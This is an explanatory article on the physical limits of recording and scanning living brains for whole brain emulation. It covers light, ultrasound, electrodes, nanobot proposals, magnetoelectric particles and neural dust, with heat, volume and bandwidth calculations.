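To record activity with light, researchers usually engineer neurons to make a protein that glows when calcium enters the cell, which happens when the neuron fires. The main obstacle is scattering, because visible and near-infrared light travels an average of only 25 to 200 micrometres through brain tissue before it changes direction. If that average distance is ℓ, the fraction of light that reaches a depth x without scattering is e^(−x/ℓ). Even when ℓ is 200 micrometres, only 0.7 percent of the light reaches a depth of one millimetre unscattered, and the fraction at one centimetre is about 2 × 10⁻²².

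Two-photon microscopy partly solves this. It uses infrared light, whose photons carry too little energy to make the protein glow unless two arrive almost simultaneously, which happens only at the focus of the laser. Any light the protein emits therefore came from the focus, however much it scattered on the way out. This works down to a millimetre or slightly more, but the human cortex is about 2.5 millimetres thick on average, and most of the brain lies deeper.

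Heat is a further limit. Each sample of each neuron takes at least one laser pulse of about 0.1 billionths of a joule. For a mouse brain, which Marblestone and colleagues round up to 100 million neurons, the power required is

10⁸ neurons × 1,000 samples per second × 10⁻¹⁰ joules = 10 watts,

or 250 times their heat limit. The same calculation for a human brain gives 8,600 watts. Very bright particles called quantum dots might reduce the mouse figure to about 0.1 watts, which is still over the limit. Neurons that produced their own infrared light when they fired would need no laser and would emit only about 0.0001 watts, but nobody had developed a suitable protein.

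Calcium is also slow to clear from a neuron, so the glow from one spike often overlaps with the glow from the next. Proteins that respond directly to voltage are faster. In 2024 Bai and colleagues used them to record more than 300 neurons in mouse cortex 400 times a second for over 20 minutes. Doing this in a person would require gene therapy and an opening in the skull. Zanichelli and colleagues consider optical recording of single human neurons unviable for now.

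Light microscopes are no better at reading the structure of a living brain. Standard ones are too coarse to trace thin axons unless the tissue is expanded, which works only on preserved tissue. Even if the resolution were good enough, one instrument working at the pace of the fast ExA-SPIM microscope would need about 5,000 years to image a human brain in 20-nanometre voxels. The work can't be divided among thousands of microscopes, as it can with a dead brain, because a living brain has to stay in one piece. It also moves with every heartbeat and keeps learning, so a slow scan would combine parts of the brain as they were at different times.

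### Ultrasound

Ultrasound can't show details much smaller than its wavelength, which is the speed of sound divided by the frequency. Sound travels through the brain at about 1,500 metres a second, so 10-megahertz ultrasound has a wavelength of 150 micrometres. At 100 megahertz the wavelength is 15 micrometres, about the size of a neuron's cell body.

Brain tissue weakens ultrasound by about 0.5 decibels per centimetre for each megahertz, so higher frequencies fade faster. At 100 megahertz the loss is 50 decibels per centimetre, a 100,000-fold drop in power, and an echo is weakened again on its way back. Bone weakens ultrasound much more. Even at 10 megahertz, half a centimetre of skull would reduce its power by a factor of about 100 billion. A wavelength of 20 nanometres would require 75 gigahertz, and if the same rule for brain tissue held, the wave would lose more than 99.9 percent of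 its power within 10 micrometres.

Researchers would also need a way to make firing neurons reflect sound differently from resting ones. Marblestone and colleagues think ultrasound would be more useful at lower frequencies, for carrying power and data to and from devices inside the brain.

### Electrodes

Electrodes detect spikes directly and with excellent timing, but only from nearby neurons. The voltage of a spike falls by a factor of e (about 2.7) with every 28 micrometres or so. If a spike next to the electrode is 100 times stronger than the background noise, the greatest distance at which the electrode can detect it is

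28 × ln(100) ≈ 130 micrometres.

Cutting the noise to a tenth would increase this to only about 190 micrometres.

In mouse cortex, about 800 neurons lie within 130 micrometres of an electrode. Software has to work out which neuron produced each spike, and Marblestone and colleagues estimate that in practice it can distinguish ten at best, with a theoretical limit of around 100. At ten neurons per electrode, a mouse brain would need 7.5 million electrodes and a human brain 8.6 billion.

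Each electrode needs a wire, and the wires displace tissue. In one experiment on macaque monkeys, researchers implanted 704 electrodes, each 50 micrometres wide and on average 2.5 millimetres deep. Each wire displaced about 0.005 cubic millimetres, and electrodes of this kind typically record about one neuron. At that rate, the wires needed to record every neuron in a human brain would take up about 350 times the brain's volume.

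Thinner wires would take up far less space. Marblestone and colleagues calculate that 7.5 million wires in a mouse brain would stay within the 1 percent limit if each had a radius of 200 nanometres, and conclude that volume alone probably doesn't rule out electrodes. Scaling their calculation up to a human brain gives 8.6 billion wires with a radius of about 90 nanometres, each several centimetres long. These would be difficult to insert, because very thin wires buckle when pushed, and inserting billions of them without cutting blood vessels might be impossible.

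Present implants are far from this scale. Neuropixels, silicon probes with hundreds of recording sites along a thin shank, have recorded up to about 100 human neurons at once, for 10 to 20 minutes during brain surgery. At 100 neurons per insertion, covering a whole brain would take 860 million insertions. The older Utah array can stay in place for years but usually records well under 150 neurons. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads, and its first three users had operated it for more than 4,900 hours by the 2025 report. In one user, some threads pulled back after surgery.

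### How far the records are from a whole brain

Nobody has recorded more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal at once. The closest anyone has come is about 80 percent of the brain in the larval zebrafish, which is possible because the larva is tiny and transparent. In worms, the most anyone has recorded is about half the neurons, for a few minutes.

Schons sets the target at 200 samples a second for each neuron. For a human brain, that comes to

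86 billion neurons × 200 samples per second = 17.2 trillion samples per second.

The table compares this with some of the largest recordings. It caps the count at 200 samples per second for each neuron, although electrodes and voltage imaging can take more.

| Recording | Neurons at once | Samples per second, each | Total samples per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm's head, moving freely | 150 | 1.7 | 255 |
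| Human cortex, Neuropixels | 100 | 200 | 20,000 |
| Mouse cortex, voltage imaging | 300 | 200 | 60,000 |
| Mouse visual cortex, calcium imaging | 75,000 | 6–10 | 450,000–750,000 |
| Mouse cortex, largest calcium recording | 1 million | 2 | 2 million |
| Whole mouse brain (target) | 70 million | 200 | 14 billion |
| Whole human brain (target) | 86 billion | 200 | 17.2 trillion |

Researchers can record a million cells 2 times a second, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, who cite a 2024 experiment by Manley and colleagues. Schons gives the rate as about 20 times a second, but this seems to be a slip, since Schons also puts the total at around a million samples a second, which fits the lower rate better. At 2 samples a second per cell, the record total is 7,000 times too low for a mouse brain and 8.6 million times too low for a human one. Even at 20, it would be 860,000 times too low for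 a human brain.

Progress has been fast. In the 1980s, by Schons's estimate, electrodes could sample about five cells 200 times a second, or 1,000 samples a second. The rate reached 2 million in 40 years, doubling about every 3.6 years. A human brain would take another 23 doublings, or about 84 years at the same pace. Even that may be optimistic, because much of the recent growth came from imaging more of the mouse's cortex from above, and light scattering prevents this approach from working deep in a human brain.

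The target of 200 samples a second is low, since a spike can come and go in the 5 milliseconds between samples. At the 1,000 samples a second in the 2013 analysis, recording a human brain would take 86 trillion samples a second. Neurons are silent most of the time, however, so the data could be compressed for storage. Marblestone and colleagues calculate that a neuron firing five times a second produces only about 45 bits of information a second, so a compressed recording of a human brain would take about 4 trillion bits a second. A destructive scan completed in one year would produce data at 150 times that rate. Getting the signals out of the brain would be harder than storing them.

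One proposal in the 2013 paper avoids this by storing the recording inside the neurons. Researchers would engineer each neuron to copy a known strand of DNA continuously, using an enzyme that makes more mistakes when calcium is high. After the person died, they would sequence the copies and use the mistakes to work out when the neuron had been active. This would need no wires and produce little heat, and it could cover every neuron that received the necessary genes. But the enzymes work at irregular speeds and drift out of step. Even with 10,000 copies in each cell, the record would be accurate to 10 milliseconds for only a few seconds, unless researchers could resynchronise the enzymes or greatly improve them. Nobody had demonstrated the method in neurons when the paper appeared.

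### What partial recordings are good for

A recording of a few neurons can still improve a model built from a destructive scan. Developers write the model's unknown numbers as θ and choose the values that minimise the error

E(θ) = Σ (recorded activity − predicted activity)²,

summed over the recorded neurons and moments in time. They then test the model on recordings they didn't use for fitting.

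This works only if there are few unknown numbers compared with the amount of data. Recording 1,000 neurons 200 times a second for an hour gives 720 million measurements. The human neocortex alone has over 200,000 synapses for each of those measurements, so the recording couldn't determine each synapse's strength. The recording could help set a few numbers for each type of neuron or synapse, and the scan would identify which type each one is.

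The zebrafish project at Harvard, Janelia and Google is especially useful for learning such general rules from animals, because its recordings and its brain scan come from the same fish. In 2025 its researchers released ZAPBench, a standard test of how well models predict the fish's brain activity. However, calcium and voltage recordings leave out much of the brain's chemistry. Researchers have sensors for dopamine, serotonin and several other signalling molecules in mice, but for only a few of the 500 to 850 peptides that studies have found in the mouse brain.

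Human recordings would be most valuable for checking an emulation. Donors with implants could look at pictures and listen to speech while researchers recorded their neurons' responses. After a donor's death, researchers would scan the brain, locate the recorded neurons and give the emulation the same pictures and speech. Jamali and colleagues found neurons in the human prefrontal cortex that respond to words with particular meanings. If the corresponding neurons in the emulation responded to different words, something would be wrong with the emulation, even if it spoke fluently.

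A random sample of 1,000 neurons can be enough to estimate an emulation's accuracy across the whole brain, just as an opinion poll can describe a large country. If the emulation correctly predicted 900 out of 1,000 neurons chosen at random, the true proportion across the brain would probably be between 88 and 92 percent. But an implant records a cluster of neighbouring neurons, usually near the surface of the cortex, so it could miss serious errors in deeper regions such as the hippocampus. Recording from several places would make the check more reliable, but the donor would need more surgery.

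## What nanobots would have to do to scan a brain

Signals fade on their way to an instrument outside the skull, and implanted electrodes take up too much room. In principle, nanobots would avoid both problems. A nanobot is a hypothetical free-moving device, about a micrometre across or smaller, that senses its surroundings and reports on them. If enough nanobots spread through a living brain, each would need to measure only what was next to it. Nobody has built such a nanobot, so both sides have to argue from designs and calculations.

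### From nanomedicine to brain scanning

The nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas worked out many of the basic ideas for medical use. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (Freitas, 1999) describes ways for tiny devices to monitor a single neuron's electrical signals without piercing its membrane. Neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, so the book suggests that a device could collect up to about 100 bits a second from each one. It also sketches a network of optical fibres inside the body that could carry 10¹⁸ bits a second.

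Others applied the idea to whole brains. Sandberg and Bostrom mention a 2006 proposal by Strout, in which a trillion nanomachines would settle in or on neurons and record how the neurons' activity was correlated. The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a wider audience. In a 2014 talk, he predicted nanobots that would "connect our neocortex to a synthetic neocortex in the cloud".

Martins, Erlhagen and Freitas (2012), in *Non-Destructive Whole-Brain Monitoring Using Nanorobots*, calculated that such a system would have to handle 5.52 × 10¹⁶ bits a second, assuming one device at every synapse. Their later paper, *Action Potential Monitoring Using Neuronanorobots*, gave a theoretical design for the electrical sensors.

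*Human Brain/Cloud Interface* (Martins, Angelica and colleagues, 2019) describes a fuller version. Its nanobots would travel through the bloodstream and cross the blood-brain barrier, the tightly joined cells that line the brain's blood vessels and keep out most large molecules and particles. "Endoneurobots" would then enter neurons and settle near the start of the axon, "gliabots" would enter glia, and "synaptobots" would sit beside synapses. All three types would transmit data wirelessly to 30 cubic centimetres of optical fibre inside the body, which would relay it to a supercomputer. In 2019 the team thought this might be possible within 20 to 30 years.

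Forecasts in this field deserve some suspicion. In 2013 Dean and colleagues, including Eth, expected nanoscale sensors and robotic devices to revolutionise health care in five to ten years, but this had not happened by the end of 2023.

Few of these proposals were aimed at safe AGI. Freitas and Martins mainly wanted to treat disease and connect people to computers. *Revival of Alcor Patients* (Merkle, 2018) proposes nanobots for cryonics, which preserves people at very low temperatures in the hope of reviving them. The nanobots would record every nerve impulse in an animal before preservation and after revival, to check whether the process had damaged its brain.

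In *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century* (2014), Eth, Foust and Whale asked whether emulation could arrive by 2063. They named tiny probes that collect data in living brains as one of the two most uncertain factors. The other was whether the culture around emulation would become cooperative or competitive. Of their four scenarios, they thought the most likely was one in which emulation succeeds and people use it for moderately cooperative ends.

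### Whether emulation needs probes in living brains

By 2017 Eth had gone further and argued that emulation is unlikely without nanoscale probes. He thinks researchers must observe the processing inside neurons in a living brain. In his view, electron microscopy can't do this because it doesn't show activity, and MRI is too coarse. A patch clamp, which measures electrical signals through a fine pipette sealed onto a cell, can follow only a few neurons at a time. He foresees no technology other than nanoscale probes that could follow many kinds of chemicals across large circuits.

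Sandberg and Bostrom thought destructive scanning and laboratory experiments could be enough, because an emulation needs only an inventory of the brain's parts and the local rules by which those parts change. But they didn't assume that a scan would reveal how each part behaves. They suggested testing this by scanning a piece of nervous system whose function researchers already know and trying to work out that function from the images alone. They accepted that if this failed, emulation would need a hybrid method or an entirely new kind of scan.

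Schons's later work supports part of Eth's case because it also treats recording brain activity as a core requirement. The claim that only nanoscale probes could make the necessary measurements seems too strong, since light microscopes, electrodes and chemical sensors already make some of them. But no existing tool can track dozens of chemicals at every synapse in a circuit, so Eth may still be right about the hardest measurements.

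Even then, his argument requires a much smaller project than the one Martins and colleagues describe. Probes in a few cubic millimetres of mouse brain might be enough to show how each kind of synapse behaves. Only a non-destructive scan would need nanobots throughout a living person's head.

### What the devices would have to do

A nanobot scan of a living person would have to:

- reach every region of the brain;
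- establish where each device is and which cell it is touching;
- measure wiring and molecules as well as spikes;
- supply the devices with power;
- get the data out of the head;
- avoid injuring the person or altering their thoughts;
- remove the devices afterwards, or leave them in place safely.

Someone would also have to make the nanobots. Martins and colleagues favour diamond-like materials for their strength, and in 2012 they assumed the manufacturing problems could be overcome. A solid diamond cube one micrometre wide contains about 176 billion atoms. A machine that placed a million atoms a second would need two days to build one. Making a cube for every neuron within a year would take nearly half a billion such machines.

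### Fitting them into the brain

N devices of volume v take up a total volume of N × v. A cubic micrometre is 10⁻¹² cubic centimetres, so a trillion devices of that size fill one cubic centimetre. The table uses Martins and colleagues' figure of 1,350 cubic centimetres for the brain. The two estimates of the number of synapses come from Zanichelli and colleagues' reference model and from Martins and colleagues.

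| Plan | Devices | Total volume at 1 cubic micrometre each | Share of the brain's volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per neuron | 86 billion | 0.086 cubic centimetres | 0.006% |
| Strout's proposal | 1 trillion | 1 cubic centimetre | 0.07% |
| One per synapse, lower count | 170 trillion | 170 cubic centimetres | 13% |
| One per synapse, higher count | 242 trillion | 242 cubic centimetres | 18% |

One device of this size per neuron would take up almost no space, but one per synapse wouldn't fit. The skull can't expand, and according to Martins and colleagues it holds at most about 150 cubic centimetres of cerebrospinal fluid. Displacing all of that fluid still wouldn't make enough room. To keep 170 trillion devices within 1 percent of the brain's volume, the limit that Marblestone and colleagues guessed for recording equipment, each could be no more than about 0.43 micrometres wide.

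Travel through the bloodstream looks feasible. The brain's narrowest blood vessels, the capillaries, are typically 5 to 10 micrometres wide, so a one-micrometre device would fit easily. Merkle points out that the vessels would bring devices to within about 20 micrometres of every point in the brain. That is close enough to detect spikes if the vessel wall didn't block too much of the signal. But about 4,000 synapses lie within 20 micrometres of a typical point, and a device inside a vessel would have no obvious way to examine them separately.

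The last 20 micrometres are the hardest because the gaps between brain cells are only tens of nanometres wide, far too narrow for a one-micrometre device. The device would have to push cells apart or go through them, and there are delicate fibres and synapses in almost every direction. It couldn't travel inside the thinnest axons either, since they are only about 50 nanometres wide.

A device small enough to fit in the gaps would have very little room for machinery. A diamond cube 20 nanometres wide contains about 1.4 million atoms. Its designers would have to build a sensor, a motor, a power supply, a computer and a transmitter from those atoms, or spread these functions across many cooperating devices. Long, thin or flexible shapes might help, but the cubic-micrometre budget would then no longer apply.

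The optical fibres need space too. Sandberg and Bostrom calculate that 30 cubic centimetres of fibre would equal about 41 percent of the brain's normal blood volume, and warn that it could obstruct blood flow if it ran through the vessels. Martins and colleagues give a larger blood volume of about 200 cubic centimetres, which would lower the share to 15 percent. Even that is a lot of fibre to put into the vessels, because the brain needs a constant supply of blood.

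### Keeping track of where they are

With 170 trillion synapses in the brain, neighbouring synapses are about 2 micrometres apart on average. The brain constantly moves much further than this. Sandberg and Bostrom cite measurements in cats, where each heartbeat moved the tissue by 110 to 266 micrometres and each breath by 300 to 950. The pauses between movements could be as short as 5 to 20 milliseconds. A nanobot that measured its position from the skull could therefore be off by dozens of synapses.

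Nanobots attached to the tissue would move with it, so they could measure their distance from each other instead. Sound travels 1.5 micrometres through the brain in a billionth of a second, so two devices that could time a pulse that precisely could measure the distance between them to within about 1.5 micrometres. Ultrasound with such a short wavelength fades quickly, but by the usual rule for brain tissue it would lose only about a fifth of its power over 20 micrometres.

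Small errors in position would add up over the thousands of steps across the brain. This might not matter much, since a map with a whole region slightly out of place could still show the right neighbours. But a device that is one micrometre out can be next to the wrong cell, so to identify a neuron it would probably have to touch the cell and follow its membrane, or recognise a chemical label. The labels could resemble E11 Bio's barcodes, but then the donor would need gene therapy as well as nanobots.

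### Reading the wiring without changing it

The proposals describe spike recording in the most detail, but spikes leave much of the wiring uncertain. Merkle gives an example from electronics that also works for a simplified neuron. Suppose the neuron fires whenever at least two of its three inputs are active. If the third input is never active at the same time as either of the others during the recording, the neuron will appear to have only two inputs and to need both.

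Merkle suggests that nanobots could fill such gaps by injecting signals, though he is not sure this would be necessary. The testing might take a long time, because a neuron with 10,000 inputs has about 50 million pairs of inputs, and trying one pair a second would take 19 months. Normal brain activity would cover many of the combinations, and nanobots could test distant neurons in parallel, but a real neuron often needs more than two inputs to fire.

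The tests could also change the brain. Where a synapse's strength depends on the timing of spikes, repeatedly triggering two neurons in sequence would alter the connection the nanobots were measuring. The donor might experience some of the injected signals as sensations or thoughts. Sandberg and Bostrom say that a scan must not significantly alter the subject's mental or neural state, because this could produce a flawed emulation. A few tests might be harmless, but millions per neuron probably would not be.

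Nanobots could instead trace the fibres directly. Sandberg and Bostrom think this appears possible, given the rest of the technology. With one nanobot per neuron, each would have to inspect about 2,000 synapses. To finish in a day, it could spend 43 seconds on each, including travel time. It would have to crawl along the outside of the fibres, through gaps much narrower than itself.

Measuring molecules would be harder still. davidad expects an emulation to require density measurements for dozens of membrane proteins, so a nanobot would have to count receptors at a working synapse without disabling them. Merkle writes that nobody has published a detailed proposal for recording every molecule of a preserved human brain without taking it apart. An emulation would probably need much less detail than that, but a living brain, unlike a preserved one, moves during the scan.

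### Power and heat

To report on every neuron 200 times a second, the rate that Schons uses as a target, the nanobots would have to send about 17 trillion bits a second, counting one bit per reading. Suppose each bit costs one picojoule, a trillionth of a joule, to collect and send. This is a round number for the sake of the calculation, since nobody has built the devices. The heat would then be

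17 × 10¹² bits per second × 10⁻¹² joules per bit = 17 watts.

The brain uses about 20 watts, so the nanobots' extra 17 watts would nearly double the heat inside the skull. Blood would carry most of it away. At a typical flow through the brain of about three quarters of a litre a minute, the blood would warm by roughly a third of a degree Celsius. Most people could probably tolerate this if the devices spread the heat evenly. Warming the blood by 2°C, the limit Marblestone and colleagues chose for a mouse brain, would take a little under 100 watts.

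At one picojoule per bit, the 2012 proposal's 5.52 × 10¹⁶ bits a second would produce about 55,000 watts, enough to heat the brain by some 10°C every second. Martins and colleagues say that their data rate may be an upper limit, because thousands of synapses receive spikes from the same neuron and the nanobots at those synapses would all transmit the same information. Recording each neuron once would avoid most of this duplication.

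More efficient devices would also help, but to send the full 5.52 × 10¹⁶ bits per second on 20 watts, the nanobots could spend no more than 0.00036 picojoules on each bit. Dean and colleagues report that a synapse uses about 10,000 molecules of ATP, the cell's main fuel, to transmit one bit, which comes to roughly 0.0008 picojoules. The nanobots would therefore have to get a bit out of the head for less than half the energy that a synapse uses to send one across a gap of 20 nanometres. No known technology comes close to this, although it is within physical limits, since the theoretical minimum for erasing a bit at body temperature is about 100,000 times lower still.

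The devices also need a source of energy. Nanowerk (2013) describes researchers' hopes for nanodevices that draw power from the brain's metabolism. At 17 watts, such devices would nearly double the brain's demand for fuel and oxygen, and the blood supply might not keep up. Ultrasound could deliver power from outside, but the skull would absorb some of it and add to the heating. Recording in short bursts or covering one region at a time could reduce both problems.

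### Whether bandwidth rules the idea out

It might seem that bandwidth alone makes a nanobot scan impossible, because a brain contains so much information and a living head has no obvious way to let it out. This depends on what the nanobots send. Sending a finished map of 3 petabytes, the top of Zanichelli and colleagues' range for a human-scale model, over a year would need

3 × 10¹⁵ bytes × 8 bits ÷ 31.6 million seconds ≈ 760 million bits per second,

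which is slower than a good home internet connection. Adding one byte for each of 30 proteins at every synapse would raise the total to about 2 billion bits a second. Raw images would be another matter. At one byte for each 10-nanometre voxel, they would come to about 10²¹ bytes.

| What the nanobots send | Bits per second | Heat at 1 picojoule per bit |
|---|---|---|
| Finished map of 3 petabytes, over a year | 760 million | 0.0008 watts |
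| Spikes compressed to 45 bits a second per neuron | 3.9 trillion | 4 watts |
| 100 bits a second per neuron, as in *Nanomedicine* | 8.6 trillion | 9 watts |
| One bit per neuron, 200 times a second | 17 trillion | 17 watts |
| Raw images of 10²¹ bytes, over a year | 250 trillion | 250 watts |
| A separate record from every synapse | 55,000 trillion | 55,000 watts |

With devices of this efficiency, heat rules out sending the data in the last row and probably the raw images. It doesn't rule out sending a finished map or a record of every neuron's spikes. The fibre network that Freitas sketched could carry any of these rates, so heat would become a problem long before the network reached capacity.

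To avoid live transmission, Merkle proposes that nanobots write what they record onto a thin polymer tape. The tape would pass into the space between cells and eventually leave the body, after which researchers could collect it. Storage would not be an obstacle, because DNA holds two bits in about a cubic nanometre, and at half that density a day's record of 17 trillion bits a second would fill only 1.5 cubic millimetres. Merkle says little about how billions of pieces of tape would leave the body, or what would happen to those that got stuck.

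Producing the finished map is the larger difficulty. To send 3 petabytes instead of 10²¹ bytes, the nanobots would have to reduce their data by a factor of more than 300,000 inside the brain. With electron microscope images, this reduction takes large computers and human proofreaders, who still make mistakes. Computing also produces heat. If the nanobots had 20 watts for a year, they could use only about half a picojoule per voxel, including the energy for sensing it. If their software needed even 1,000 operations per voxel, at one picojoule each, the scan would produce 38,000 watts of heat for the whole year.

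A nanobot touching a synapse might not need images. It could directly measure a few useful quantities, such as the synapse's size and the number of each kind of receptor. Designers would have to decide in advance which quantities mattered, but they could send the nanobots back if they chose wrongly.

The donor would keep learning during the scan, so a map that took a year to make would mix synapses as they were in January with others as they were in December. Devices stationed at every synapse could avoid this by all measuring at the same moment, storing about 18 bytes each and sending the results later, but the 170 cubic centimetres of devices this requires don't fit. One device per neuron would fit easily, but each would need time to visit all its neuron's synapses. These devices could revisit the synapses that changed most, but they would first have to identify them.

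### Avoiding harm and getting out again

Martins and colleagues call their system non-invasive, but in a footnote they assume that "millions" of micrometre-sized nanobots could take up positions in the brain with no disruption, or in some cases minimal disruption. One nanobot per neuron would require 86 billion, and one per synapse thousands of times more. Martins and colleagues also need to show that the nanobots would cause so little disruption, since this is one of the main things their proposal depends on.

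Even rare faults could matter in a scan that used so many nanobots. If one in a million broke down, a scan with one per neuron would have 86,000 breakdowns. A device that stopped sending data would make little difference, but one that blocked a capillary or kept triggering a neuron could do damage. Sandberg and Bostrom conclude that nobody knows enough about how such machines would interact with cells and tissue to say whether a non-destructive scan is feasible.

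To leave, the nanobots would have to release their cells, return to the blood vessels and cross the barrier again without making it leak. If 99.99 percent of them succeeded, 8.6 million would remain in the brain. Martins and colleagues expect diamond-like devices to be safe enough to stay in the body for long periods. But diamond doesn't dissolve, so the body couldn't easily break down devices that turned out to be harmful.

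### If a superintelligence could build them

None of these budgets proves that a nanobot scan would break the laws of physics, so a superintelligence might solve problems that defeat human engineers. But the safety argument needs emulations to arrive before AGI. If only a superintelligence can build the nanobots, humanity will have had to survive its arrival without help from emulated people. Anyone who doubted the superintelligence's goals would also have good reason to keep its devices out of volunteers' brains.

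The same manufacturing skill would make destructive scanning much easier. Merkle imagines covering the exposed surface of a preserved brain with an array of probe tips 100 nanometres apart. Each tip would record the atoms in its own square, then the machine would remove that layer and start on the next. He estimates that it would scan about a millimetre a day, so a brain 100 millimetres thick would take roughly 100 days. Unlike nanobots, the tips wouldn't have to move between living cells, keep a donor cool or leave the body afterwards.

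Sandberg and Bostrom make a similar point about gradual replacement, in which artificial parts would replace a living brain piece by piece. They argue that any technology capable of that could certainly take a brain apart and scan it. People who learned to build nanobots would therefore probably manage a destructive scan well before a non-destructive one.

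## Getting tiny devices into the brain: what experiments have shown

Researchers have put objects much simpler than a scanning nanobot into the brains of living mice, sometimes by the million. These objects differ greatly in what they can do, though news reports tend to call them all tiny robots. A passive particle may carry a drug or show up on an MRI scan, but does nothing else. An externally powered device turns light, sound or a magnetic field into electricity, and stops working when the source is off. An autonomous robot would navigate on its own, choose what to measure and report the result. The experiments that have made headlines used particles and externally powered devices.

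### The blood-brain barrier and the ways past it

A device that travels through the bloodstream has to leave it to reach a neuron. Capillaries in most organs are slightly leaky, but in the brain, proteins called tight junctions seal together the cells of the vessel wall. These cells also form few of the vesicles (small membrane bubbles) that carry fluid across vessel walls elsewhere, and pumps on their surface return many foreign molecules to the blood. Oxygen, alcohol and other small molecules that dissolve in fat pass through the cells' membranes. Glucose needs a transport protein, and most large molecules can't cross.

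One way past the barrier is to imitate a large molecule that can cross it. Transferrin, the protein that carries iron in the blood, binds to receptors on the vessel wall. Researchers attach cargo to an antibody that binds to the same receptors. A cell in the wall wraps the receptor and cargo in a vesicle, and some of the cargo comes out on the brain's side. Drug developers use this route for antibodies and enzymes, but it wouldn't suit a nanobot one micrometre wide, because the vesicles are about a tenth of that width.

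Focused ultrasound forces the barrier open. As Dean and colleagues explain, an array of transducers sends out pulses with slightly different delays, so that the waves add up at one chosen point. To correct for distortion by the skull, a computer can adjust the delays using a model of the bone built from a CT scan. To open the barrier, doctors usually inject microscopic gas bubbles, which swell and shrink in the sound waves and push on the vessel wall. The wall typically reseals within about a day. Researchers have used the method to let drugs and nanoparticles diffuse into the brain, but too much pressure can cause bleeding and swelling. Opening the barrier throughout the brain at once would also let in blood proteins that it normally keeps out.

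Molecules and small particles can get round the barrier through the nose, by travelling along the smell nerves that run from the top of the nasal cavity into the brain. Usually only a tiny fraction of the dose reaches the brain. Rodent experiments probably overstate how well this would work in people, since smell-sensing tissue covers about half of a rat's nasal lining but less than a tenth of a person's.

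Injecting devices with a needle avoids the blood-brain barrier, but it requires surgery and reaches only a small region. If devices spread 500 micrometres in every direction from the needle tip, covering a human brain would take more than two million injections.

### Particles that respond to magnets

Magnetoelectric particles are small because they contain no circuits. Each combines a material that changes shape slightly in a magnetic field with another that produces a voltage when squeezed or stretched. Low-frequency magnetic fields barely weaken as they pass through the head, so a coil outside the head can activate particles at any depth.

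Several teams have also used magnets to pull the particles out of the bloodstream. *Magnetoelectric nanomaterials for wireless peripheral nervous system interfacing* (Bonato, Carbone and colleagues, 2026) reviews an early attempt by Guduru and colleagues, who injected particles 30 nanometres wide into the tail veins of mice and applied a magnet for about half an hour. Microscopes showed particles in the brain tissue. Electrodes then detected electrical signals at the frequency of the applied field, but the experiment lacked the controls needed to tell whether the signals came from neurons or from the particles.

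In *4009 Magneto-electric nanoparticles (MENs) cobalt ferrite-barrium titanate (CoFe2O4–BaTiO3) for non-invasive neuromodulation*, Nguyen, Vriesman and colleagues (2020) described a similar experiment in which they watched the neurons directly with a two-photon microscope. They drew the particles to the mouse's cortex with a field of about 5,000 gauss, then activated them with a field of about 450 gauss. Bonato and colleagues put the dose in a related study led by Nguyen at roughly 10 micrograms. At 30 nanometres across, that would be about 130 billion particles, more than one for every neuron in a human brain. Only a small fraction crossed the blood-brain barrier, and the particles remained effective for less than a month.

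Making and injecting enough particles is therefore not much of an obstacle when they are this simple, but getting them where they are needed is harder. A magnet's pull weakens quickly with distance, and a magnet outside the head is only a few millimetres from a mouse's cortex but several centimetres from the deepest parts of a human brain. Bonato and colleagues note that researchers have not yet studied in depth how the particles travel to their target or how long they stay there.

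Kim, Kent and colleagues (2024), in *Magnetoelectric nanodiscs enable wireless transgene-free neuromodulation*, injected discs 250 nanometres wide and 50 nanometres thick directly into the brain. In one experiment, they put 2.25 micrograms of these discs into the ventral tegmental area, a reward centre deep in the mouse brain. That is roughly 170 million discs, judging by their size and the density of such materials.

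Each disc generates about 37.5 microvolts, but a neuron fires only after its voltage rises by at least 15 millivolts, 400 times as much. Kim and colleagues suggest that many small voltage changes add up as the field alternates. In their model, a neuron covered with closely spaced discs reaches its firing threshold within two seconds if each disc contributes more than 24.5 microvolts. The model is only qualitative, and it doesn't explain why fields alternating more than 150 times a second silenced cultured neurons until the team switched the fields off.

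Mice with discs in the reward centre came to prefer the chamber where the researchers ran the magnets, but mice whose discs lacked the voltage-producing coating did not. When the team put the discs into one side of a movement centre, the magnetic field made the mice turn in circles.

The discs are too slow to imitate individual spikes. In cultured neurons, the response took most of a second to peak. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to solve this in *Magnetic‐Driven Torque‐Induced Electrical Stimulation for Millisecond‐Scale Wireless Neuromodulation*, using magnetic discs that twist in the field and press on separate voltage-producing particles. They reported millisecond-scale timing and activated neurons in the amygdala, a deep region involved in fear.

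However, none of these particles sent information back. Kim's team could see neurons responding in living mice because they had engineered the cells to glow when active and put an optical fibre into the brain. The discs also have no individual addresses, so every disc within range of the coil receives the same command.

### Neural dust and its successors

In *Neural Dust* (2013), Dongjin Seo and colleagues proposed "neural dust", thousands of free-floating sensors, each 10 to 100 micrometres wide, that would report neural activity from inside the brain to a transceiver under the skull. The transceiver would send ultrasound to a sensor, where a crystal would convert it into electricity. When nearby neurons fired, the voltage between two electrodes on the sensor would change how the crystal reflected the sound, and the transceiver would detect the change in the echo.

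In the proposal's calculations, ultrasound delivers far more power to such small devices than radio waves do. An ultrasound link could deliver about 500 microwatts to a sensor 100 micrometres wide and 2 millimetres deep in the brain. Radio waves would deliver about 40 picowatts at a similar scale, less than a ten-millionth as much.

The devices that researchers went on to build were much larger. *Next-generation probes, particles, and proteins for neural interfacing* (2017) gives the size of an early demonstrator as 800 micrometres. According to *Biomimetic Exogenous "Tissue Batteries" as Artificial Power Sources for Implantable Bioelectronic Devices*, it recorded from a nerve and a muscle in anaesthetised rats, not from the brain. Martins and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the technology "currently employs" thousands of sensors 10 to 100 micrometres wide, but that description fits the proposal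 better than any device then in use.

Shrinking the sensors makes it harder to distinguish the neural signal from noise, but larger sensors would take up too much space because a scan would need so many. A cube 10 micrometres wide, the smallest size in the proposal, has a volume of 1,000 cubic micrometres, so one per neuron would take up 86 cubic centimetres of a human brain. At 100 micrometres wide, the sensors would take up more than 60 times the volume of the brain. Fewer would be needed if each sensor covered several neurons, but the spikes it recorded would then have to be matched to individual neurons.

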